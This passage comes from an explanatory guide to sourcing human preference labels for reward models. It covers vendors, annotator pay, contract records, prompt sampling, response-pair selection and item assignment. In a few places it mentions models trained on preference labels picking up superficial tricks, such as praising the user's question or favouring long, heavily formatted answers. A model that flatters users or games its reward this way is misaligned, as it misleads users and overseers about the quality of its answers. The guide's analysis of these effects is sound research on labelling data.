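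The best-documented of these is Meta. *Llama 2* (Touvron et al., 2023) describes collecting about 1.4 million comparisons in 14 weekly batches. The first batch had 5,561 comparisons and the last had 249,356. As labels came in, Meta retrained its reward models and used them to train five successive versions of its chat model. Before each round of training, it collected comparisons on the latest version's responses to keep the reward models accurate.

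As the chat model improved, Meta's annotators marked more pairs as nearly equal and fewer as clearly different. Touvron and colleagues attributed this to both responses being good. The same trend in a buyer's data therefore doesn't necessarily mean that its annotators have stopped trying. The Llama 2 rounds don't show how much it helped to label responses from the latest model, because Meta did not compare those labels with an equally large set on the first model's responses.

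Example answers written by people don't go stale in this way, because developers use them at the start of training, before there is a chat model to match. A sensible contract would let the buyer switch some booked hours to writing examples or prompts if training is running late.

### The vendors in 2025 and 2026

Scale AI and Surge AI supplied much of the human feedback for the first chatbots. *Feeding the machine* (Dzieza and Field, 2025) reports that in early 2024, when laboratories wanted their chatbots to learn to code, Scale asked the staffing agency Mercor for 1,200 software engineers. Mercor's founder, Brendan Foody, then decided to bypass Scale and supply the laboratories directly.

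In June 2025 Meta took a 49% stake in Scale and hired its chief executive. Rival laboratories moved work to other vendors because they doubted that Scale was still neutral. Demand tripled overnight at Handshake, which runs a job-search network for students and graduates, and the vendors Turing and Labelbox gained too. Some customers later returned to Scale, at least in part.

The revenue figures for these companies differ in how far a reader can trust them.

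| Vendor | Revenue | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Surge AI | More than $1 billion in 2024 | Press reports |
| Scale AI | $870 million in 2024 | Press reports |
| Handshake AI | More than $150 million a year, at its November 2025 rate | Dzieza and Field, no source given |
| Mercor | $614 million in the first half of 2026 | Financial documents seen by The Information |

Dzieza and Field also report rough estimates from investors and industry insiders that laboratories spent over $10 billion on training data in 2025. About five companies accounted for most of it.

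A growing part of that money goes to professionals who write rubrics. Preference labels can teach a model superficial tricks, such as praising the user's question, whereas a rubric lists specific criteria for grading a response. One that OpenAI published, for a question about an unresponsive neighbour, gives credit for advice to check for a pulse, find a defibrillator and perform CPR, and for meeting 16 other criteria. Writing a single rubric can take ten hours or more, and industry sources told Dzieza and Field that laboratories order tens or hundreds of thousands of them for one training run. Vendors also sell simulated software in which models practise office tasks. Surge's chief executive, Edwin Chen, says demand for the older kinds of data is still growing, but his company sells them. A buyer of preference labels in law or medicine is probably competing with rubric projects for the same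 people.

No public evidence shows which vendor's labels are best. Chen calls most competitors "body shops", Foody describes Surge and Scale as outdated crowdsourcing companies, and both say Scale had quality problems before Meta's investment. A buyer can't tell from the size of a vendor's workforce, such as the more than 700,000 graduates Scale claims, who will work on a particular order. A buyer can find out more by giving two vendors the same few hundred items before committing to either. NVIDIA's data can't be used for this comparison because its two vendors labelled different kinds of items.

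Vendors also handle confidential material. According to 茄子, Meta suspended its work with Mercor after a cyberattack in March 2026 and had not resumed it by July. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) treats Meta as a lost customer. Mercor's funding announcement, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026), presents working for both laboratories and other businesses as an advantage: "What we learn on one side makes us better on the other." A buyer should ask whether that learning would include its own instructions and prompts, and set limits on this in the contract.

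### What annotators earn

Advertised pay varies widely, even for similar work. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* compared adverts open to American residents on 4 December 2026. In the typical kind of work, the best-paying platform offered 4.35 times as much as the worst. The widest gap was in law, medicine and finance, where Surge advertised $300 an hour and Volga Partners $24. A year earlier, Surge was offering startup chief executives and venture capitalists as much as $1,000 an hour, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*.

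Adverts don't show how many hours people get. Mercor says it pays its contractors more than $4 million a day, and The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) gives their number as 30,000. That averages about $133 each a day, which is about eight hours' work at $16 an hour or less than one hour at $150.

In November 2025 Mercor ended a project in which about 5,000 people tagged Instagram videos for Meta at $21 an hour, then invited them to do the same job for $16. Dzieza notes that the new rate was below the minimum wage in California and some other states. Nearly every Mercor worker in the investigation said that demands grew while time limits and pay shrank as projects went on. These interviewees are not a random sample, and many wrote rubrics or tagged videos rather than comparing responses. A Mercor spokesperson replied that the work is project-based and can stop at any time,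 and that many complaints came from people expecting a full-time job. Workers have also sued Mercor, Surge and Scale, alleging that the companies misclassified them as independent contractors.

Buyers sometimes cause vendors to cut pay or rush annotators. People across the industry described the same sequence to Dzieza, in which a laboratory tests a batch and asks for something slightly different, the new tasks take longer, and the vendor's original quote no longer covers them. A buyer can prevent this by agreeing to renegotiate the price whenever it changes the instructions, and by requiring notice before the vendor cuts pay or time limits. Work also stops while the laboratory tests each batch, and annotators who have learned the task may take other jobs. Paying them a retainer during the pause could cost less than calibrating their replacements.

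Paying professional rates also buys far fewer labels. If a vendor keeps a third of a $500,000 contract, roughly Mercor's share, about $333,000 is left for annotators. At an assumed six labels an hour, that buys about 67,000 labels from people earning $30 an hour, or 13,000 from people earning $150. Including the vendor's share, the price per label rises from $7.50 to $37.50.

### Data to require in the contract

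Before work starts, the buyer should ask the vendor for five kinds of record in addition to the final label for each item, because most of them can't be reconstructed afterwards. The buyer could train on the final labels alone, but could not then find out why a batch was bad, or whether different annotators would have produced a different model.

| Record | What the vendor should supply | What the buyer can check with it |
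|---|---|---|
| Annotator identifiers | A pseudonym for each person that never changes, with relevant qualifications, languages and country | Whether a few people produced most of the labels, and whether the pool changed between batches |
| Every individual label | Each annotator's original mark, including preference strength, before any vote, average or correction | How much annotators really disagreed |
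| Timestamps | When the annotator opened and submitted each item, and which versions of the model and instructions were in use | Whether people rushed, and which labels are stale |
| Assignment rules | How the vendor decided who received each item, and which items people skipped | Whether two groups differ in judgement or just saw different items |
| Rejected work | Every label the vendor removed or replaced, with the reason, including those of dismissed annotators | Whether quality checks removed careless work or unpopular opinions |

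Buyers are probably most likely to overlook the record of rejected work. If a vendor keeps only the most similar labels for each item, as NVIDIA's team did, and deletes the rest before delivery, the buyer will see high agreement but can't tell how much of it came from the filtering. A bonus for high agreement gives the vendor a reason to drop labels that disagree, so it is safer to pay the vendor for following the agreed procedure.

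Timestamps should come from the labelling page, not from the time tracker used for pay. One worker Dzieza interviewed switched off the tracker while reading instructions, and kept working unpaid after reaching the time limit, for fear of dismissal. Payroll records would have made this person look faster than they were.

When a buyer uses two vendors, the same worker can have two pseudonyms. Data workers often sign up with several companies at once, so one person could label the same item twice and appear in the data as two people who agree. To prevent this, both contracts would have to specify a shared method that gives each worker the same pseudonym at both vendors.

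Before signing, the buyer should ask for a sample file with all of these fields filled in. A vendor that can't produce one may not be recording the information.

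## Choosing the prompts and response pairs

The prompts a developer sends to annotators determine which subjects the reward model learns about, and the response pairs determine which differences between answers it learns to detect. Careful labelling can't make up for a poor choice of either, because the reward model would still have to extrapolate to cases the labelled data doesn't cover.

### Where prompts come from

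A company that already has a product can take prompts from its logs. Ouyang and colleagues took most of the InstructGPT prompts from customers trying out an early version in a web interface, where a recurring notice told them that OpenAI might train on what they typed. The researchers removed near-duplicates, screened the training prompts for personal information and kept at most 200 prompts from each customer. The cap limited each customer to about 0.6% of the reward model's roughly 33,000 training prompts, even if that customer had sent thousands of similar ones. They put all of a customer's prompts in either the training data or the test data, so the tests measured how well the model served new users.

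OpenAI's annotators sorted the reward model's customer prompts by use:

| Use | Share |
|---|---|
| Generating text | 45.6% |
| Open question answering | 12.4% |
| Brainstorming | 11.2% |
| Chat | 8.4% |
| Rewriting | 6.6% |
| Summarising | 4.2% |
| Classification | 3.5% |
| Other | 3.5% |
| Answering from a supplied text | 2.6% |
| Extracting information | 1.9% |

Generation and brainstorming make up 57% of these prompts. Classification and question answering make up about 18%, though they fill many public collections of language tasks because they are easy to grade automatically. OpenAI trained versions of GPT-3 on two such collections, FLAN and T0, and compared them with a version trained on example answers to its own prompts. Annotators preferred the FLAN version 30% of the time and the T0 version 27%. The collections differed from OpenAI's data in their answers as well as their prompts,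 so the prompts may not explain the whole gap.

Logs contain only what people ask of the current product. Customers rarely gave the original GPT-3 models instructions, so OpenAI had to ask its annotators to write the first ones. The annotators invented tasks of any kind, wrote instructions with several worked examples, and wrote prompts based on the plans customers had described when applying for access. A developer could give a vendor the same kind of brief. Vendor-written prompts can fill a known gap, such as questions about Polish tenancy law, and they raise fewer privacy problems than logs. However, people who write prompts for pay may write tidier and more complete requests than customers do.

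Developers without a product often use conversations that users of other companies' products have shared. ShareGPT has about 90,000 conversations that ChatGPT users volunteered up to April 2023, and WildChat has about a million, collected up to April 2024. NVIDIA took over 95% of the prompts in its *HelpSteer2* dataset from ShareGPT (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024). It added some proprietary prompts for summarising documents, extracting information and answering questions about them, because businesses need these tasks and ShareGPT contains few of them.

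About 29% of the shared conversations in HelpSteer2 run to several turns. To avoid licensing problems, NVIDIA replaced ChatGPT's answers between the user's messages with ones from its own model. A follow-up such as "make the second one shorter" was written in reply to ChatGPT's answer, so it may not fit the replacement.

Annotators can also write prompts as they label, as PRISM's participants and Meta's annotators for Llama 2 did. This produces prompts that are not already circulating online, but the mix depends on what the annotators find interesting or easy to think of.

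### Sampling by topic and complexity

A developer usually has far more prompts than it can afford to label. Taking a random sample would reproduce the original mix, including its repetition. NVIDIA chose HelpSteer2's prompts in a more deliberate way:

1. It removed prompts that its annotators could not judge.
2. A program called BERTopic grouped similar prompts into about 1,000 topics.
3. NVIDIA sampled evenly across the topics, so that a rare topic got as many prompts as a common one.
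4. A language model rated each prompt's complexity from 1 to 5. Complex prompts often contain several requirements at once.
5. NVIDIA sampled evenly across the complexity levels, except that level 5 got double weight. Levels 1 to 4 therefore had a target of one sixth of the prompts each, and level 5 had a target of one third.

Sampling evenly across topics can change the mix a lot. Suppose a chatbot's traffic falls into five topics and the developer can label 1,000 items.

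| Topic | Share of traffic | Items if sampled like traffic | Items if sampled evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homework | 50% | 500 | 200 |
| Work emails | 30% | 300 | 200 |
| Travel plans | 14% | 140 | 200 |
| Tenancy disputes | 5% | 50 | 200 |
| Medicine doses | 1% | 10 | 200 |

If the developer samples in proportion to traffic, the reward model is trained on only ten items about medicine doses, where a bad answer could do the most damage. Sampling equally from each topic solves this but leaves 300 fewer items for homework, which covers everything from fractions to French history. Some kinds of homework question may then be missing, although homework makes up half of the chatbot's traffic.

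The complexity step changes the mix again. If 40% of real prompts were at level 1 (the simplest) and 5% at level 5 (the most complex), NVIDIA's weights would change those shares to about 17% and 33%. The reward model would then be trained on fewer examples where the best answer is a single line, and it might learn to favour long answers for every prompt.

Even sampling also makes test results misleading unless the developer corrects them. Suppose the reward model picks the better response on 60% of homework items and 85% of items in each of the other topics. Its accuracy is 80% on an evenly sampled test set, but 72.5% when weighted by real traffic. Even sampling also depends on how the software divides prompts into topics. If it splits homework into three topics, homework gets three of seven equal shares, or 43% of the items, without anyone having decided to give it more.

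For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA used stratified sampling, which means dividing prompts into groups and sampling from each. They took general and science prompts from WildChat, partly to avoid overlap with HelpSteer2, and grouped them by topic and complexity. They took code and multilingual prompts from ShareGPT and grouped them by language, and the languages kept roughly their ShareGPT shares. Python makes up 38.2% of the code part, while Bash makes up 1.0%, or about 90 items. Indonesian makes up 2.1% of the multilingual part, or about 170 items. The Bash and Indonesian items are probably too few to teach a reward model much about either language. A buyer whose vendor proposes stratified sampling should ask whether the groups will get equal or proportional shares.

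### Prompts the pool cannot judge

HelpSteer2's annotators all lived in the United States and were fluent in English. NVIDIA did not expect them to know other languages, so it removed every prompt that a language detector marked as non-English. It also removed prompts that contained snippets of popular programming languages, because the annotators lacked programming expertise. The annotators' skills therefore limited which prompts the dataset could include, and a reward model trained on it had to rely on what it had learned from other data to judge code or languages such as French.

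NVIDIA restored both kinds of prompt in HelpSteer3-Preference, but only after recruiting software engineers and fluent speakers to judge them. It would make sense to decide which prompts matter first, then hire people who can judge them. If the budget doesn't allow that, the developer should at least record which prompts it removed, or it may later mistake a gap in the data for a weakness of the model.

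Annotators change the mix further when they skip items. NVIDIA told its annotators to skip anything with personal information, and OpenAI told its annotators to skip prompts whose task was very unclear. Both instructions are reasonable, but messages about people's own lives probably meet these criteria more often than textbook questions do, so skipping may remove more of them. Comparing the topics of the labelled prompts with the topics ordered would show whether this had happened.

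### Whether the author of a prompt should judge the replies

An annotator with the right skills may still not know what the person who wrote the prompt wanted. Suppose a shopkeeper asks a chatbot to shorten an apology to a customer, and the shorter version leaves out the offer of a refund. The shopkeeper would reject it, but an annotator who sees only the text might prefer it because it is brief. OpenAI asked its annotators to infer the user's intent as best they could, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the annotators' inferences may differ from what the user intended.

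There is little direct evidence on how often this happens. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) reports that human judges agreed on 94% of comparisons for ordinary prompts, but on only 40% once the prompts had been personalised for a particular kind of user. Because the sample was small, the second figure has a margin of error of 43 points. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) offers an analogy. It compared the emotions that writers assigned to their own posts with the ones that outside annotators saw in them. The two matched almost perfectly when the language was explicit, but when it was vaguer, the annotators missed some of the writers' emotions and added others. For example, one writer tagged a single cheerful line introducing a pet dove with love, excitement and optimism, and a stranger could hardly have guessed all three.

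There are also good reasons not to rely on prompt authors as judges. People often ask a question because they don't know the answer, so they can't tell whether a confident reply is correct. A paid annotator who invents a prompt doesn't really need an answer and may not care much which response is better. If each author is the only judge of their own items, nobody can measure disagreement. *Whose Gold?* (2026) had to leave PRISM out of a comparison of annotator pools for this reason.

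Whether a prompt's author should label the responses depends on what the label is for. The author is the best judge of whether a reply met their need, a specialist is a better judge of whether it is correct, and neither has special insight into the developer's policy. A developer that wants to draw on both could ask authors to add a sentence about what they were trying to do, then show it to the other annotators. Having authors and other annotators label a few hundred items, with and without that sentence, would show how much of the authors' intent is missing from the prompts.

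### How the prompt mix changes the models

HelpSteer3-Preference provides the most detailed evidence from human labels, because Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA trained reward models on different parts of the dataset, starting from the same model each time. They tested the reward models on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, two benchmarks that measure how often a reward model picks the response already known to be better. In RM-Bench's hard pairs, the worse response is longer or has more formatting.

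| Labels used for training | RM-Bench | RM-Bench, hard pairs | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| General, science and code | 79.9% | 71.1% | 73.7% |
| Multilingual | 82.4% | 80.0% | 69.4% |
| Code only | 73.5% | 52.2% | 72.0% |
| Everything | 78.5% | 71.9% | 68.9% |

Training on all the data gave lower overall scores than training on either the English parts or the multilingual part alone, so adding more kinds of prompt did not help here. The English and multilingual reward models seem to have learned to treat length differently. When both responses were short, each model picked the better one about 85% of the time. When the worse response was long, the English model's accuracy fell to 59.8% and the multilingual model's to 78.3%.

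Having many prompts on a subject doesn't guarantee a good reward model for it either. The model trained only on code scored 54.8% on JudgeBench's coding items, close to chance. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because their annotators also considered comments and coding style, whereas the benchmark measures only whether the code is correct.

NVIDIA then used the reward models to train a chat model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Its score on Arena Hard, a set of difficult user requests, rose from 62.4 to 87.0 with the English reward model but only to 69.8 with the multilingual one, even though the multilingual one had done better on RM-Bench. Each training run also used the prompts from its own reward model's data, which were in English for one run and in other languages for the other, so the gap doesn't show that English labels are better. The parts of the dataset also differ in vendor, annotators,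 guidelines and size, any of which could explain some of the results in the table.

Testing a reward model on the kinds of prompt it will be used on is sensible, but it doesn't reliably predict how training will turn out. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) examined this with ten reward models, treating each in turn as the true standard. When a reward model was used to pick the best of several answers, its accuracy on maths prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with the quality of the maths answers it picked, while its accuracy on other kinds of prompt had correlations of only 0.24 to 0.34. With reinforcement learning, the advantage of matching prompts disappeared, and the correlation for maths was 0.15.

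Most other recent experiments concern the prompts used to train a chat model by reinforcement learning, after annotators have finished. These prompts matter for labelling because a reward model trained on the labels has to score the answers to them. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), another NVIDIA project, found that prompts unlike the reward model's training data often made training unstable or caused it to collapse. The team therefore used only prompts from its preference dataset at this stage. A subject missing from the labels may be hard to train on later. The team also left out maths and competitive programming, where a program can check answers more reliably. Including maths prompts at this stage had lowered the score on AIME25, a maths exam, by 2%.

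*Rufus-Air* (2026) reports a similar problem with the prompts from HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic's early work. Using them unfiltered noticeably damaged the model's other abilities, especially coding. In *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training* (2026), favouring the HH-RLHF prompts that a small model predicted would be informative made training 1.24 times as fast as uniform sampling and raised the final score from 17.4 to 18.1. That test used a single model with 1.7 billion parameters.

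Narrow prompt sets can also make feedback look better than it is. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) compares training with random rewards on 10,000 mixed prompts and on 100 maths prompts. It argues that if a model already tends to answer a narrow set of prompts correctly, even random rewards can reinforce those answers and may raise its scores. An improvement after training on such a set is therefore weak evidence that the labels were good.

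None of these experiments changed only which prompts people labelled while keeping the annotators, guidelines and responses the same. A developer could come close by drawing two samples of equal size from one of its own labelled datasets, one spread evenly across topics and one in proportion to traffic. It could then train a reward model on each sample and test both models on new traffic.

### Which models should write the responses

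Labels become outdated as the model being trained changes, which is a reason to collect responses from the current version of that model (on-policy responses). Published datasets often contain few or none. NVIDIA took HelpSteer2's responses from three generations of its own models (86.2% in total), from Mixtral, an open model (7.9%), and from human writers (5.9%). Each pair combined two different sources. HelpSteer3-Preference used 17 models from several companies. Variety suits a public dataset because its creators don't know which models its users will train.

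A developer with one model to train has a harder choice. Most of the recent evidence comes from studies of DPO, which trains directly on the pairs, and these studies use labels from software instead of people. In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained three models on the same prompts, using either a fixed set of responses from other models or each model's own responses. The table shows the percentage-point change in each model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark.

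| Model being trained | Other models' responses | Its own responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | +3.1 | +9.5 |
| Zephyr-7B | +12.7 | +5.6 |
| Zephyr-7B, after a round on other models' responses | +3.0 | +12.5 |
| Phi-2 | +0.2 | −1.6 |

Sun and colleagues explain this with two stages. In the first, a model needs varied responses to learn what people generally prefer, and its own responses are too limited. Once it has learned the basics, it gains more from high-quality pairs, which it can now generate itself. Llama-3 had already reached the second stage, Zephyr reached it after one round, and Phi-2 never did. The explanation fits the results, but it is based on only three models.

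*CroCo* (2026) supports using on-policy data for a multilingual model, EuroLLM-9B. DPO on another model's responses gained at most 1.7 points over the starting model, and often nothing, whereas on-policy DPO won in 10 of 14 settings. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, found that a modest amount of on-policy data can be enough. Replacing 10% of the data with pairs whose rejected response came from the model itself raised the model's AlpacaEval score from 34.5 to 39.4 when the preferred responses were good, but only from 25.8 to 27.7 when they were poor. Replacing 20% did no better than replacing 10%.

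On-policy responses seem less important for testing a reward model. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, test pairs of responses from the model being trained did not consistently predict its final quality better than pairs from other models. A team whose chat model is still weak could therefore start with responses from several stronger models and move to its own as it improves. This advice may not carry over to labelling for a reward model, which, unlike DPO, has to score new answers.

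### Close pairs and clear pairs

The developer also has to decide how different the two responses should be. A trained reward model can predict this before anyone labels the pair, by scoring both responses and taking the difference, or margin. One reason to prefer small margins is that unexpected labels change the reward model more than expected ones. If the model rates a pair 50–50, the adjustment is 0.5 whichever response wins. If it rates a pair 95–5, the annotator will usually confirm its prediction, so the expected adjustment is only about 0.1 (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95).

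Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, tested the idea with DPO. They had a model based on Llama-3-8B write eight responses to each of 20,000 prompts, and labelled either the pairs with the smallest margins, the pairs with the largest margins or random pairs. Labelling the pairs with the smallest margins produced the best chat model, and labelling those with the largest produced the worst. Adding the 5,000 prompts with the largest margins to the other 15,000 made the model worse. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) also argues, from theory, that near-ties are the most informative pairs to label.

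Yang and colleagues used another reward model, PairRM, in place of annotators. Unlike people, such a model picks the same one of two nearly equal responses every time. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days. They were so inconsistent on pairs they had first marked "slightly better" that the researchers kept only the "much better" pairs for testing models.

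*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) compares each annotator in HelpSteer3-Preference with the others who labelled the same item. The annotator preferred the same response as the others 96.35% of the time when their preference was weak, and 100% of the time when it was strong. The difference is small partly because NVIDIA had already filtered out most of the disagreement and the comparison counted only cases where the others agreed on which response was better.

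Without such filtering, agreement can be much lower. *ReFigBench* (2026) asked people to compare attempts at rebuilding scientific figures as editable slides. An automated judge also scored the attempts. Where its scores differed by less than 2 points, it agreed with the human choice 46.7% of the time, no better than chance. Where they differed by 5 to 10 points, it agreed 70.2% of the time. The judge's errors may explain some of the low agreement, but on the 154 pairs that more than one person judged, people agreed with each other only 59.1% of the time.

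Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, give a formula for this kind of error:

P(annotator picks the better response) = sigmoid(β × difference in quality)

β is the annotator's skill. Suppose one model writes both responses and their quality is normally distributed. If β times the standard deviation of quality is 1, annotators pick the better response about 67.5% of the time. Doubling either their skill or the spread of quality raises this to 77.8%. Choosing more varied responses can therefore improve the labels as much as hiring better annotators, and it may cost less. By the same theory, comparing responses to different prompts should give more accurate labels, since these differ more in quality on average. But this seems a poor use of annotators, who would have to make judgements such as whether a good limerick is better than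 a good answer to a tax question.

Unreliable labels can cancel the advantage of close pairs. Suppose the reward model gives each of two responses a 50% chance of being better. A label from an annotator who is right 95% of the time then provides 0.71 bits of information, while one from an annotator who is right 60% of the time provides 0.03 bits, about 25 times less. A pair with a small predicted margin is especially useful to label only if the reward model fails to detect a difference that people would find obvious, and not if the responses really are about equally good.

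*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite of Yang and colleagues' result, even with a large language model as the annotator. The experiment collected responses from 30 open models, and the annotator labelled one pair for each prompt. Pairs with a large predicted difference in quality produced better reward models and chat models than random or highly uncertain pairs. In some comparisons, selecting pairs this way needed only a sixth as much data as standard methods.

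Pan and colleagues' results may reconcile the two experiments. Improving the preferred responses in their DPO data, while keeping the difference in quality about the same, raised the AlpacaEval score by 7.1 to 8.7 points. Making only the rejected responses worse raised it by 0.8 to 1.4 points. With 30 models to choose from, a large difference probably means that the preferred response came from a strong model, so the benefit may come from that response's quality. Yang and colleagues drew all eight responses from one model, so a large difference in their data is weaker evidence that the preferred response is good.

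A developer that pays human annotators should look for pairs that its reward model scores almost equally but annotators can judge confidently, with at least one good response in each. It could have several annotators label a few hundred pairs with close scores, see which kinds they find clear, and then have more of those kinds labelled. It should also have a random sample of pairs labelled throughout the project, because agreement rates measured only on selected pairs don't apply to ordinary ones.

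## Assigning items to annotators

Once a developer has its prompts and response pairs, it has to decide which annotator labels which item. This decision determines how much each annotator influences the reward model, and whether the developer can later tell differences between annotators from differences between the items they labelled.

### Queues, random lists, routing and blocks

In an open queue, all items are in one list and each annotator takes the next one when ready. This is the fastest method because no item has to wait for a particular person to be available, but it doesn't limit how much one person labels.

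With random assignment and a cap, software shuffles the items and gives each annotator a separate list, up to a maximum such as 300 labels. After a deadline, it randomly reassigns any unfinished items. The project takes longer because the fastest annotators run out of items while slower ones still have some.

Routing by skill limits who can receive an item. For example, NVIDIA reserved the coding items in HelpSteer3-Preference for people with software engineering experience. In a fixed block, both the items and the people who label them are chosen in advance. Everyone on the project might label the same 50 items, or each team of three might get its own 50.

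These methods are easy to combine. A developer could route medical items to doctors, assign them at random among the doctors, and give every doctor one common block of items.

### Matching people to projects

Before assigning items, a vendor has to decide who joins the project. Scale AI's *How We Engineer World-Class Data at Scale* (2026) describes a "contributor-project fit model" that estimates how well a person would do on a specific project. The model uses the person's background, skills, profile and earlier work on Outlier, Scale's platform for annotators. Scale then offers each person the projects that suit them best, and the results feed back into the model. In Scale's example, a computer science graduate starts with basic coding evaluations and moves on to harder projects as their record grows.

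This is the vendor's own account of its product. Scale says its customers accept 97% of its data on first delivery, and credits its whole system of quality checks, which includes matching. It gives no comparison between matched and unmatched annotators, so the figure doesn't show what matching adds. A buyer should also ask how Scale defines good work for the model. If the model selects people who agree with reviewers, the pool will gradually fill with people who share the reviewers' tastes, which would spoil a survey of opinion.

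Annotators describe a much less orderly process. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* draws on more than 50 interviews with people who worked for Outlier and its competitors. The Outlier workers all feared the "Empty Queue", when no tasks are left. One worker in Portugal sometimes got an email at about 1 a.m. announcing new tasks that were gone by morning, and called the work "more like a lottery than a stable workflow". A British worker spent two hours preparing for a project that never ran.

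Dzieza's *You Could Be Next* reports similar accounts from Mercor's workers. A worker with the pseudonym Katya joined a project that was paused two days later and then cancelled. Her next offer came on a Sunday evening, with an introductory call 45 minutes later. On that project, managers would announce tasks half an hour ahead, and people dropped what they were doing and raced one another while a progress bar ran down to zero. A screenwriter heard for five weeks that a paused project was about to restart. Managers removed people who couldn't keep up with new targets and recruited replacements. When one worker asked how long a set of tasks would last, another added that they would like to know whether they could sleep.

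These accounts are compatible with Scale's, because a vendor can choose suitable people and still invite far more of them than it has work for. AlgorithmWatch's reporting also dates from about a year before Scale's post, Dzieza's examples come from a different vendor, and neither set of interviewees is a random sample.

A rush for tasks is a problem for buyers because it changes who produces the labels. A batch released at 5 p.m. in California appears at 1 a.m. in Lisbon. If annotators finish it in three hours, the labels come mostly from people who were awake and free then, regardless of the quotas the vendor met when recruiting. Giving each annotator a personal list of tasks that stays open for two days would avoid this.

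If a developer replaces annotators partway through a project and the labels change that same week, it can't tell whether the new model or the new annotators caused the change. Keeping some of the original annotators helps, as does asking the newcomers to label a sample of earlier items.

### When a few people supply most of the labels

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained a model to answer questions by browsing the web. OpenAI hired 56 contractors for the project, ten through Upwork and 46 through Surge AI. The five most productive supplied about half of the data, counting both comparisons and example answers.

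The paper's account of data collection mentions hourly pay but not a queue, so the method of assignment may not explain the imbalance. An open queue does allow this result, though. If five people want full-time hours and everyone else drops in occasionally, the queue will keep giving items to those five.

A developer can summarise the imbalance with an effective number of annotators:

effective number = 1 / (sum of the squared shares)

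If 56 people each do an equal share of the work, the effective number of annotators is 56. With WebGPT's shares it is about 18 at most, and lower if the work was also uneven within the two groups. If the contractors differ in how much they like long answers, for example, the average preference in the data depends on who happened to be hired about as much as it would with 18 people doing equal amounts of work.

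A cap of 5% per person would have cut the top five contractors' share from about 50% to 25%. The other 51 would have had to do 50% more work, or OpenAI would have needed more contractors. The cap might also have made the labels worse, since the most productive contractors may have been the most careful. Nakano and colleagues don't report quality by contractor, so we can't tell. A developer that checks quality as it goes could raise the cap for people whose labels stay good.

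Small categories need their own cap on each annotator's share of the items, in addition to the overall cap. Someone who labels only 2% of a project could still label nearly every item in a small category, such as questions about Bash scripts, and the reward model would learn that person's preferences about Bash.

### Separating the annotators from the items

Assignment can also make two groups of annotators look different when they aren't. Suppose a project has a day group and a night group, and both would choose the longer response on 70% of homework items and 40% of email items. Homework items arrive mostly during the day and emails mostly at night. The table shows what happens if each group labels 1,000 items.

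| Assignment | Homework items | Email items | Share choosing the longer response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day group, open queue | 800 | 200 | 64% |
| Night group, open queue | 200 | 800 | 46% |
| Either group, random assignment | About 500 | About 500 | About 55% |

With the queue, the day group seems to like long responses much more, although the groups have identical tastes. Statisticians call this confounding. Two possible causes vary together, so analysts can't use the data to separate their effects, as with NVIDIA's two vendors.

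Confounding can also hide a real difference. If the night group chose the longer response 18 points more often on both kinds of item, its figure under the queue would also be 64%, and the groups would look the same.

Random assignment solves the problem by giving both groups nearly the same mix. With 1,000 items each, chance would rarely move a group's share of homework by more than 3 points, which would change its figure by about one point. Shuffling separately within each topic and weekly batch makes the mixes even closer. The groups' real tastes still affect the labels, but they affect every topic equally. With the queue, the day group's tastes would largely have set the reward model's standard for homework.

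Items that require specialist skills, such as those involving a drug dose, have to go to qualified annotators, but the developer can still assign them at random within that group. It can then compare specialists with other annotators on a few hundred items that both can judge, such as polite refusals or requests to shorten an email.

Letting annotators skip items can undo random assignment. WebGPT's contractors could skip a comparison by flagging its question as one that made no sense or shouldn't be answered. Towards the end of the project, Nakano and colleagues removed this option because they thought contractors were overusing it. If one group skips most of its medical items, the groups' labels are no longer comparable, even though the software assigned the items randomly. A developer that allows skipping should record who skipped what and compare the skip rates.

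The position of the responses on the screen can also confound comparisons. Suppose annotators choose the left-hand response 70% of the time when two responses are equally good. A developer that always puts its new model on the left will see it win 70% of comparisons with an equally good old model. If software picks the order at random for each label, the new model wins 70% of the time when it is on the left and 30% when it is on the right, or 50% overall.

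The response order should vary between annotators who label the same item, as well as between items. With the 70% bias, two people who see an equally good pair in the same order will agree 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), and two who see it in opposite orders will agree 42% of the time. Showing everyone the same order therefore makes them look more consistent than they are. Random order also makes it easy to check individuals for bias, because an unbiased annotator with 200 labels should choose the left-hand response between about 43% and 57% of the time.

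Swapping which response appears on the left keeps the errors from favouring one model across the whole dataset, so the reward model is trained on labels with noise instead of a consistent bias. It doesn't correct individual labels, so if an item has only one, the annotator's preference for the left may still have decided it.

### Where to put the overlap

The layout of the items that several people label determines which kinds of disagreement a developer can see.

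Suppose 60 annotators each produce 200 labels, for a total of 12,000. The developer uses 9,000 labels on items that only one person labels and reserves 3,000 for overlap, meaning items that more than one person labels. The next section covers how much overlap to use, so the amount is fixed here. The annotators form 60 × 59 / 2 = 1,770 possible pairs. In every layout below, each annotator uses 50 labels on shared items.

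| Layout | Different shared items | Items that two annotators have in common |
|---|---|---|
| Random trios: three people drawn afresh for each item | 1,000 | About 1.7 on average |
| Fixed teams: 20 teams of three, each with its own 50 items | 1,000 | 50 with each of two teammates, none with the other 57 people |
| Common block: everyone labels the same items | 50 | 50 |

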